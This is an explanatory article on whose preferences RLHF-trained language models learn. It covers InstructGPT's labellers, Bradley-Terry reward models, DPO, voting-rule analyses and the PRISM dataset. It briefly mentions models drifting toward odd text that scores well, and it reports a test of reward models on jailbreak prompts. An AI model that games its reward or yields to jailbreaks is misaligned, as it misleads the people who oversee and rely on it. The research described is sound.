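# Whose preferences a language model is aligned to: average labellers, specific populations and the cultural bias of English-only training

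## How does a language model acquire anyone's preferences?

A large language model is a program that produces text one word or word-fragment at a time. Developers first train it to predict how a text continues, using a vast body of writing, most of it from the internet. They then train it to act as an assistant that answers questions, ideally without doing harm. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so for this second stage developers pay people, called labellers, to write example answers and judge which of several answers is best. The training moves the model towards the kind of answer the labellers favoured.

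Developers have usually pooled these judgements into one dataset without recording or using who made each one. For years nearly all of the material was in English. In January 2022 the American company OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a family of models tuned this way, and conceded that the method might align models with the wrong people's preferences in three respects. Researchers have been testing those three possibilities ever since. Their tests are easier to understand once one knows how a labeller's click changes a model.

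### From text prediction to an assistant

A base model has been trained only to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a note about the Gregorian calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had later training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped. The base model could already produce the fact, and the later training changed which of many possible continuations comes out.

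That later training, called post-training, is small compared with the first phase. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, puts it at under 2% of the computing power and data used for text prediction.

The process starts with instruction tuning. Labellers write good answers to a set of instructions, and the developer trains the base model to reproduce them, using the same word-by-word prediction as before. This teaches the model to answer at all, but it is expensive because someone has to write every answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that people often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one.

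In the next step, preference tuning, the instruction-tuned model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a labeller picks the better one. Much of what the model learns from these choices is manner. In one of Lambert's examples, a user panics about a presentation the next day. One answer tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking; the other begins with sympathy and then gives similar advice. Neither contains an error, and people differ on which is better.

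Comparisons cover only the answers that labellers happened to see, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices on answers they never saw. It reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. To connect these numbers with choices, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

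The chance that the labeller picks A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 point higher, and 95% when A scores 3 points higher. Adding ten to every score would not change these chances, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero.

The reward model starts out with poor scores and improves by lowering a loss, a number that grows with the error of its predictions. For each comparison the loss is

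loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) )

Suppose the current scores are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. If the labeller picks A, the higher-scoring answer, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap about 2.7 times as strongly. The two effects balance when 73 judgements in 100 favour A. The formula includes the prompt and both answers but not the labeller, and this omission is the underlying cause of the problem with pooling.

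In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No labeller takes part any longer. That carries a risk, because the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what the labellers judged, and a model under pressure to score well can drift towards strange text that happens to get high marks. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is the instruction-tuned one. The quantity to maximise becomes

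r(answer) − β · log( p(answer) / p_start(answer) )

where p is the probability that the model under training gives to the answer, p_start is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI used a β of 0.02. An answer that had become a thousand times as probable as at the start would then lose about 0.14 points of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason for the penalty: without it a model may collapse into giving one high-scoring answer over and over. The whole procedure, from comparisons to penalty, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

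Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the model that maximises the quantity above gives each answer a probability proportional to p_start(answer) · exp(r(answer)/β). Turned round, this means that the reward of an answer equals β · log( p(answer) / p_start(answer) ) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so the common term drops out, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

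loss = −log σ( β · log( p(chosen) / p_start(chosen) ) − β · log( p(rejected) / p_start(rejected) ) )

with σ(z) short for 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and takes larger steps on the pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler engineering and steadier training. For the question of whose preferences a model acquires, DPO makes little difference. It uses the same comparisons from the same people under the same Bradley-Terry assumption, and the labeller is as absent from its formula as from the older one.

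### The people behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT is worth a close look, because OpenAI documented its labellers in unusual detail. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, and hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They describe them as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey:

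| Question | Answers of the 19 respondents |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%; Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 5% each |
| Ethnicity (adds up to more than 100%) | Southeast Asian 52.6%, White 31.6%, Latinx 15.8%, Black 10.5%, East Asian 5.3%, Middle Eastern 0%, Indigenous, Native American or Alaskan Native 0% |
| Age | Under 35: about 74%; from 35 to 54: 21%; from 55 to 64: about 5%; nobody older |
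| Gender | Male 50.0%, female 44.4%, nonbinary or other 5.6% |
| Education | High school 10.5%, undergraduate degree 52.6%, master's degree 36.8%, doctorate 0% |

The table gives only a rough picture of the team, because fewer than half of its members replied and an entry of 5% represents one person. The ethnic categories did not include South Asians, which may explain why more than half of the respondents ticked "Southeast Asian" when only 22% were Filipino. The respondents were young and well educated by the standards of almost any country. Americans and Canadians together made up little more than a fifth of them, so any cultural slant in InstructGPT cannot be attributed simply to a mostly North American team.

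OpenAI wanted a team alert to the preferences of different groups, but its screening also selected these 40 people for agreement with its researchers. Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. The researchers also graded how carefully candidates replied to delicate prompts. OpenAI could not, for legal reasons, hire by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech, and took the answers into account.

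Even so, the labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high for such a complex task, and note that researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time. That is a fair reading, but it is also fair to call the figure low, since two people choosing at random between two answers would agree about 50% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label each of most comparisons, so any disagreement about those could not be detected.

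The material was almost entirely English. An automatic classifier identified about 96% of roughly 110,000 items as English, and the researchers suspected the true share was 99% or more. The rest were in at least 20 other languages, including Swahili and Malayalam. Labellers had instructions to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, but when a simple instruction was in a language they did not speak, they sometimes ran it through a translation service and judged the result. The finished model could follow instructions in other languages, but often answered in English.

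Ouyang and colleagues ask whose preferences they aligned their model to, and they name four influences on the tuning data. The most obvious is the labellers. Another is the researchers, who wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Some of their instructions were value judgements. During training, labellers had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The evaluation instructions also told them that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" need not be the American one.

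The third influence is OpenAI's customers, whose requests determined what the labellers judged. Labellers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts used for example answers, but customers supplied about four fifths of the 33,207 prompts used for comparisons and all 31,144 used for reinforcement learning. The fourth influence is the narrowness of that customer base. For most of the project, people got access to the models through a waiting list, and the first names on it came from OpenAI's employees. GPT-3 and the text it learned from also had an influence, which Ouyang and colleagues mention but leave off their list because it covers only the tuning data.

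### Two tests of wider agreement

OpenAI tried two ways of finding out whether people other than its labellers liked InstructGPT. In one, it hired a second set of contractors who had produced no training data and had not gone through the screening. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers, who had chosen the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time.

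In the other test, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on the judgements of four, and checked how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the unseen group with 69.6%. This small drop is some evidence that the reward models had learned more than the quirks of individual labellers.

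Neither result is much evidence about the preferences of a wider public, because two samples from one narrow pool can agree perfectly with each other and still differ from everyone else. The second set of contractors came from the same two vendors as the first. In the reward-model test, all five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues limit the finding to "held-out labelers drawn from the same set as the training labelers".

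The first test also used a weak baseline, GPT-3, which often failed to follow instructions. In one example the researchers selected, the prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT began the story. People with strongly opposed values could agree on which response was better.

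The mix of prompts also means that an average over them hardly reflects disagreement about values. Nearly half were requests to generate some piece of text, such as a story or an advertisement. Among the prompts for training the reward model, labellers marked 7.7% as requests for opinionated content and 1.1% as requests for a moral judgement. As a rough calculation, suppose a group shares the labellers' taste on every other prompt but reverses all their choices on the opinionated 7.7%. If the reward model were equally accurate on all kinds of prompt, its overall accuracy would be about three and a half points lower for this group than for the labellers, hardly more than the drop OpenAI measured and called good generalisation. In both the post and the paper, OpenAI calls for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

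### The three claims of January 2022

OpenAI made these concessions in a single paragraph of the post's section on limitations. It wrote that in many cases "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable". For example, it said that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, that group's preferences "should be weighted more heavily". It also said that InstructGPT, which was trained on English instructions, was "biased towards the cultural values of English-speaking people". The company added that it was studying disagreements among labellers to condition its models on the values of more specific populations.

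The paper followed in March and is more guarded on every point. The post doubts averages "in many cases", while Ouyang and colleagues limit this doubt to cases of disagreement. They write only that "we may want" to give minorities extra weight, and they would give it to labellers who belong to the group, whereas the post refers to the group as a whole. This matters because a developer can only give weight to judgements that exist, and the survey of InstructGPT's labellers recorded no Middle Eastern or Indigenous respondents. The main text of the version that Ouyang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2022 omits the remarks on averages and minorities.

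The two documents differ most in their claims about English. The post states as fact that English instructions bias the model towards English speakers' values. The paper, in its discussion of limitations, only gives the language of the labellers and the data as an example of how unrepresentative the team was. OpenAI had no measurements to support the stronger claim. Its evaluations covered truthfulness, toxicity, stereotypes and ordinary language tasks, and none compared the model's values with those of any population. The claim was plausible, but English instructions were only one of several possible causes, along with the large amount of internet text GPT-3 was trained on and the largely Asian team of labellers.

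Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that no training process can align a system to everyone's preferences at once or produce trade-offs that everyone would endorse. They suggest models that different groups could steer or tune for themselves, but point out that somebody would still have to decide which groups get their own model.

### Where the judgements come from now

The 2022 procedure is now part of a longer one. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. This newer kind raises few questions about whose preferences the model learns, because a correct sum is correct everywhere. Those preferences still enter through preference tuning, where RLHF remains the dominant method.

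But human labellers no longer make all the comparisons. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues already described a line of work in which a tuned language model judges the answers and people contribute only a written rubric for it to follow. Lambert's book now has sections on such AI feedback, on rubrics for individual prompts, and on Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and compares answers using a written list of principles. Another section covers model specifications, documents in which a developer sets out how its model should behave.

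With these methods, the preferences that count are mostly those of the people who write the principles, who are far fewer than the labellers and easier to identify. Labellers may still have some influence, because a judging model interprets the principles with habits from its own training, which may well include the pooled comparisons of earlier labellers. But labellers always had less control than the phrase "human feedback" suggests. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that people with authority over the labellers, such as a project manager or the client who ordered the data, often choose which values to put first. OpenAI's researchers had this authority in 2022 through their instructions, screening test and chat room, and written principles make the same authority visible.

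The mathematics of the procedure is not specific to English. A comparison between two answers in Swahili enters the loss exactly as an English one does, provided the developer finds someone who reads Swahili to make it.

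## What happens to disagreement when preferences are pooled?

For any two answers, a pooled dataset shows only what share of the judgements favoured each, and training searches for the single set of scores that best fits these shares. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the preferences of a "mythical" user. This user is neither a typical labeller nor an average of what all the labellers want, although OpenAI's phrase "the average labeler preference" suggests one or the other. Whether this user fairly represents real users depends on how the real users disagree.

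### A lukewarm majority and a determined minority

Suppose 80% of the labellers belong to group 1, whose members choose answer A over answer B 65% of the time, and the other 20% belong to group 2, whose members choose B 95% of the time. When the developer pools their judgements, A wins 0.80 × 65% + 0.20 × 5% = 53% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of p corresponds to a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)), so the reward model scores A about 0.12 points above B.

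A developer who fitted a separate reward model to each group would get very different gaps:

| | Share of labellers | Choose A | Score gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 65% | +0.62 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 5% | −2.94 |
| Pooled judgements | 100% | 53% | +0.12 |
| Weighted mean of the two groups' gaps | | | −0.09 |

If average welfare means the average of people's own scores, B is the better answer, and pooled training picks A.

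This happens because a vote compresses strength of preference. Measured by the score gaps, group 2's preference is nearly five times as strong as group 1's, but its vote is only three times as far from an even split (45 points against 15). Group 1 is four times as large, so it shifts the pooled vote 12 points towards A, while group 2 shifts it 9 points towards B. Nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time, so even if group 2 thought A catastrophic, A would still win with at least 52% of the pooled vote.

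Preference tuning can then make a model give a narrowly preferred answer almost every time. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, a score gap of 0.12 and OpenAI's penalty strength of 0.02 multiply the odds of A over B by exp(0.12/0.02), or about 400. A model that began by writing each answer half the time would end up writing A more than 99% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal, but Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that strong optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model.

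The verdict for B assumes that one point of score represents the same amount of welfare in both groups, which the judgements don't establish. Bradley-Terry scores measure how consistently people choose, and people in group 2 may be consistent because a lot is at stake for them or merely because they read more carefully. If a point in group 2 were worth less than about 84% of a point in group 1, A would again have the higher weighted mean.

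Even someone who accepts the assumption could not tell from the pooled data which answer is better. A different population, in which every labeller picks A 53% of the time, would produce the same pooled votes, but its average welfare would favour A. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no deterministic method using only anonymous comparisons, however many, can always rank answers by average welfare. Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to the curve that turns score gaps into choices. Unless that curve is a straight line, populations with different welfare can produce identical votes. A better loss function would not help, because the pooled data lack the information needed to tell these populations apart.

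### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but does not reach the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, a moment of carelessness, or a difference between the instructions that two labellers received. They give the example of an assistant for American school pupils applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback makes the assistant mention the grants less, which helps most users a little but harms the poorer ones a lot.

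With only two answers, pooled training follows the majority, but with more it follows the Borda count, a voting rule known since the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen labeller prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained under the Bradley-Terry assumption ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts, assuming unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

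The proof is short, especially in the version that Halpern and colleagues give. Write P(y over z) for the share of labellers who prefer answer y to answer z. When the loss has reached its minimum, a tiny change in any one score no longer lowers it, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero. Working out that derivative gives

average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = average over z of P(y over z)

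The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for y against the whole field. This predicted rate is the same increasing function of the score r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count has a higher score, and vice versa. Training gets every answer's overall win rate right, even if that means getting particular pairs wrong. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the underlying identity in 1929, in work on scoring tournaments.

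Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Each colour's Borda count, in whole votes, is the number of times somebody ranks it above another colour:

| | Votes against red | Votes against blue | Votes against green | Total |
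|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives red the highest score, although three out of five people put blue first. Red scores about 0.31 above blue, and blue scores about 1.24 above green. The fitted model predicts that people choose red over blue 58% of the time, but only 40% of them do.

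Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a clear failure because an answer that most people rank first should win. But someone choosing one colour of paint for the group might reasonably pick red, since nobody ranks it last, while two out of five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broadly acceptable options and penalises polarising ones. They also report the classic objection that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Chatbots' opinions can seem bland in this way, although Borda is only one possible reason.

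Critics of pooling thus make two opposite complaints, that the majority has too much power, as in the Pell Grant example, and that it has too little, as in the colour example. Both problems follow from the way the Borda count treats strength of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces how much each person likes an answer with a percentile, the share of all answers that person likes less. Some information about strength survives, because an answer near the top of somebody's list counts for more than one in the middle, but a matter of life and death at the top of one list counts the same as a whim at the top of another. They add that a rule that gave extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous too.

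Siththaranjan and colleagues found this compromise in a real dataset, published by Anthropic, in which labellers judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, without indicating in the combined data which instruction applied to which pair. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%. The conflict was between two sets of instructions, so the experiment is evidence about how pooling produces a compromise, not about populations with different values.

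### Choices that look like housekeeping

An option's Borda count depends on the alternatives it is compared with, and in preference tuning the developer chooses those alternatives. In the colour example, suppose green makes up only a small part of the pool from which pairs are drawn. Red's unanimous win over green then adds less to its count. If green's share of the pool falls below one fifth, blue has the higher Borda count, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

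Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, under ordinary Bradley-Terry training, adding paraphrases of one answer can change the scores of unrelated answers. This matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. The proposed repair gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but somebody still has to define when two texts count as similar.

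According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems collect several judgements on each pair of answers and keep only the majority verdict. Most engineers would call this data cleaning, but it replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. With the same five people, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so the top colour is now blue.

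Some reward models can also rank two answers the wrong way round when every labeller agrees which is better, a failure that no voting rule in ordinary use shares. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this happens for some populations when the reward model is a simple one that adds up fixed features of the text. The model has to score every possible answer with one set of parameters, so training cannot set each score independently. Training fits the comparisons that affect the total loss most, and can get a unanimous but less influential one wrong. The proof does not show how common such cases are.

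### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, shows that there are limits to how good a voting rule can be. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He proved that no such rule without a dictator can both respect every unanimous preference and make the order of any two options depend only on how people rank those two. Pooled training, in the idealised form that amounts to a Borda count, has no dictator and respects unanimity, so it must break the remaining condition, as it does in the colour example. Blue beats red by three votes to two when they are the only options, but red wins when green is added, even though nobody ranks green above red.

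The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that under any rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible winners, and doesn't let one voter dictate the result, a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three people who favour blue pretend to like red least, red's count falls from 7 to 5, and blue wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers could steer a reward model this way. The risk looks modest when labellers are contractors who see a small sample of pairs and do not know how others will vote, and larger when an organised group supplies much of the feedback.

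These theorems show that every rule fails for some pattern of opinion, not that pooled training goes wrong on any particular dataset. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that such worst-case results ignore how preferences are distributed in real data. Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that return a definite ranking, so one way around it is to let the result vary. This suits language models better than elections, because a model can give different answers on different occasions.

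Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore propose a rule called maximal lotteries. It is based on a game in which two players each secretly name an answer, and the player with the preferred answer wins the margin by which people prefer it to the other. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing answers at random that no opponent can beat on average. In the colour example, it always chooses blue, because a majority prefers blue to either rival.

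Choosing at random among options becomes useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The colours' Borda counts are equal, so pooled training would favour whichever colour got slightly ahead by chance. The maximal lottery instead chooses each colour with probability one third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that this is the only randomised rule that satisfies probabilistic versions of Arrow's main conditions. They also show that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates the maximal lottery. That method uses no reward model and trains the language model against copies of itself to seek answers that people prefer to whatever an opponent might produce.

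However, maximal lotteries do little for a minority by themselves. In the two-group example, A wins 53% of the votes, so the maximal lottery always picks A. The rule depends on majority preferences and ignores how strongly the minority objects. Methods with other goals include maximin training, which aims to help the worst-off group.

### How much welfare can pooling lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage using distortion, which is the best average welfare that any permitted model could achieve divided by the average welfare that the trained model achieves. A distortion of 1 means the trained model does as well as any permitted model could, and a distortion of 2 means it achieves half the average welfare that was possible. They rate a method by its worst-case distortion over all the populations it might face.

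In their model each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and chooses between two answers by a personal Bradley-Terry formula. A parameter, written η here, sets how sharply choices follow utilities: the chance of choosing x over y is σ(η · (u(x) − u(y))). If people faced with their most and least favourite answers pick the wrong one 1% of the time, η is log 99, or about 4.6. Most of the results turn on one expression:

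D = (η / 2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

D is the slope of the choice curve at an even split, divided by the curve's average slope between an even split and the strongest possible preference, so it measures the same compression that made group 2 lose. At η = 4.6, D is 2.34.

No method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many possible answers. The proof constructs a population whose votes don't reveal the best answer. In this population, 2.3% of people have a utility of 1 for answer a and 0 for everything else, while the remaining 97.7% have 0 for a and 0.01 for each of the others. Votes between any two answers then split almost exactly in half, even though a gives 2.34 times the average welfare of any other answer.

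Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. At η = 4.6 it guarantees 43% of the best possible average welfare, whatever the population and however the developer selects the pairs. For the Borda count, and so for RLHF without a drift penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit of D squared, or 5.50, which corresponds to a guarantee of 18%. The true worst case lies between the two figures. They show that it is strictly worse than Nash learning's, and that for large η it is at least about η, roughly twice D.

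The results for RLHF become much worse when training penalizes drifting from the starting model. Suppose there are three answers, a, b and c. Most people like c best and get a little value from a and none from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all the comparisons in the dataset involve c. Both a and b usually lose to c, but the minority's votes can give b a slightly better record against it, so the reward model ranks b above a. This ranking does harm if the starting model almost never writes c and the penalty keeps it that way, because training then has to choose between a and b, and it chooses b, which hardly anybody wants. In examples of this kind, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with η. If the developer selects the two answers in a pair jointly instead of independently, the distortion has no upper limit. DPO shares these results because it is mathematically equivalent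 to RLHF in this setting.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) argues that this picture is too bleak. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the second reads more as a refinement than a rebuttal. It attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model tends to write. In the example with a, b and c, that mismatch is enormous. Oko and colleagues analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, which are scores limited to a set range, and let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the mismatch. In a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly in proportion to η times B. A tenfold mismatch gives a B of 2.3 and a thousandfold mismatch gives 6.9, so making the mismatch a hundred times larger only triples B.

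When the two sets of answers have the same distribution, RLHF's distortion grows in proportion to η, as Nash learning's does, though RLHF's constant may be larger. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its lay summary that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences".

The two sets of results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch and explicitly leave open the case of no mismatch, while Oko and colleagues bound the mismatch and clip the rewards. Which case resembles real training remains in dispute. In the classic procedure, both sets of answers come from the instruction-tuned model, so a close match is plausible. A developer who reuses comparisons of other models' answers, as DPO makes easy, has less reason to expect a close match. The milder result, from Oko and colleagues, therefore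 seems the better guide to carefully run RLHF, while the harsher one is more relevant to training on reused comparisons. Neither paper measures the welfare loss from a deployed model.

Both papers also evaluate a model only by its average. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population. A model could reach a distortion of 1 and still serve a small group badly.

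### When averaging is right

Pooling is the right remedy for the errors labellers make when they misread prompts, get tired or guess. All these criticisms leave out such errors, because they assume that labellers' choices reflect their real preferences. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had a truly better answer and each labeller independently picked it about 84% of the time, two labellers would agree in about 73% of cases, close to the observed rate. A majority vote would then be right 93% of the time with three labellers and 97% with five. A reward model trained on single judgements gets a similar benefit by averaging out errors over many similar comparisons.

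Siththaranjan and colleagues make this defence precise. They split each person's liking for an answer into the population average and a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent from answer to answer and all follow the same distribution, and a mild technical condition holds, pooled training ranks the answers by average welfare. This is because the difference between two deviations is as likely to favour one answer as the other, so the answer with the higher average wins more than half of the votes between them. It also does better than the lower-average answer when each is compared with the remaining answers.

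Disagreement about values tends to violate the condition. People's reactions to an essay on abortion are spread differently from their reactions to a soup recipe. In the two-group example, the deviations are lopsided: 80% of people lean slightly further towards A than the average does, and 20% lean very far towards B. Hiring more labellers from the same groups makes the pooled answer more precise, but these deviations still do not cancel out.

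The defence is probably sound for much of what assistants do. Labellers who disagree about which summary is clearer may well be applying the same standard with some random error. But it is a mistake to treat disagreement as noise on every prompt by default, because the same agreement rate has another explanation. If 84% of people firmly preferred one answer in each pair and 16% firmly preferred the other, two randomly chosen labellers would again agree about 73% of the time. Taking the majority verdict would then remove the 16% from the data without correcting any errors.

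### How repeated labels tell noise from disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context without knowing who had made each judgement. Their reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, and from these ranges they compute r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the answers explains. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 on the harmlessness ones, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The method could therefore detect hidden context but not identify what it was, since careless clicking and differences in values both count as hidden context.

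A more direct test is to show the same labeller the same pair again, some time later. People who guessed will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict others. People with firm views will repeat them. The three populations below all give A 53% of the pooled vote:

| Population | Two different labellers agree | One labeller gives the same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 53% of the time | 50% | 50% |
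| The two groups of the earlier example | 50% | 62% |
| 53% always choose A, 47% always choose B | 50% | 100% |

Agreement between labellers is the same in all three cases, which differ only in how often people give the same answer when asked again. The difference between the two columns is twice the variance, across people, of each person's own chance of choosing A. If the difference is zero, everyone has the same chance of choosing A, and pooling loses nothing. A large difference means that the pooled figure conceals stable disagreement between people.

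Theory suggests that a little more data from each person can reveal much more about their preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people the population contains and in what proportions. Gölz and colleagues note that many repeated comparisons could recover each person's utilities, apart from an arbitrary zero point, and reduce the distortion to 1. The time a labeller takes to decide also carries some information about strength of preference.

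Repeated labels cost money that could buy new comparisons. A labeller who remembers the earlier verdict may repeat it, which makes a guess look like a conviction. A labeller may also be consistent for a poor reason, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. The developer must keep a record of who judged what, and even then a stable split between labellers shows only that they differ. Finding out whether the people on one side share a country, a language or a religion requires asking them.

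## Do populations differ in what they want from a model?

Most preference datasets record little about the people who made the judgements, so Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. In late 2023 they used Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Two samples roughly matched the British and American censuses on age, ethnicity and gender. Another 33 national studies covered the rest of the world, with quotas to stop Europeans and North Americans from dominating. Everyone had to speak English, and the sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

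Participants filled in a survey about themselves and then held six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they liked, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants received no guidelines on what counted as a good answer, whereas OpenAI had selected InstructGPT's labellers partly for agreeing with its researchers.

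Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each beat the others, then repeated the ranking for parts of the sample. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics but not in the free conversations, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

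Some of this movement is probably due to chance. Rankings from random samples of 100 participants were noisy, and the top ten models were hard to tell apart, so a small change in ratings could move a model several places. At least 600 of the 1,500 participants were in the British and American samples, which left a few hundred at most for any other region.

Kirk and colleagues' simulation with the two census-matched samples is more informative. It let a subset of participants choose the model they rated highest, then measured how well that model suited everyone else. Larger subsets made better choices. When only American men chose, the population as a whole tended to do worse than when a representative sample chose. When 100 white Americans chose, the population did slightly better on average than when 100 representative Americans chose, but non-white participants did worse. No model came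 close to pleasing everyone. The most popular one in the US had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer, compared with 25% by chance.

### Answers too alike to disagree about

PRISM's participants could choose only among answers that models had written. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that this restriction hides much of the disagreement between people. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular and one is better written than the rest, religious and secular labellers will both pick that one. The dataset then records a unanimous preference, and the reward model learns to reward good writing. Asking each labeller a second time would not expose the problem,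 because they would all choose the same answer again.

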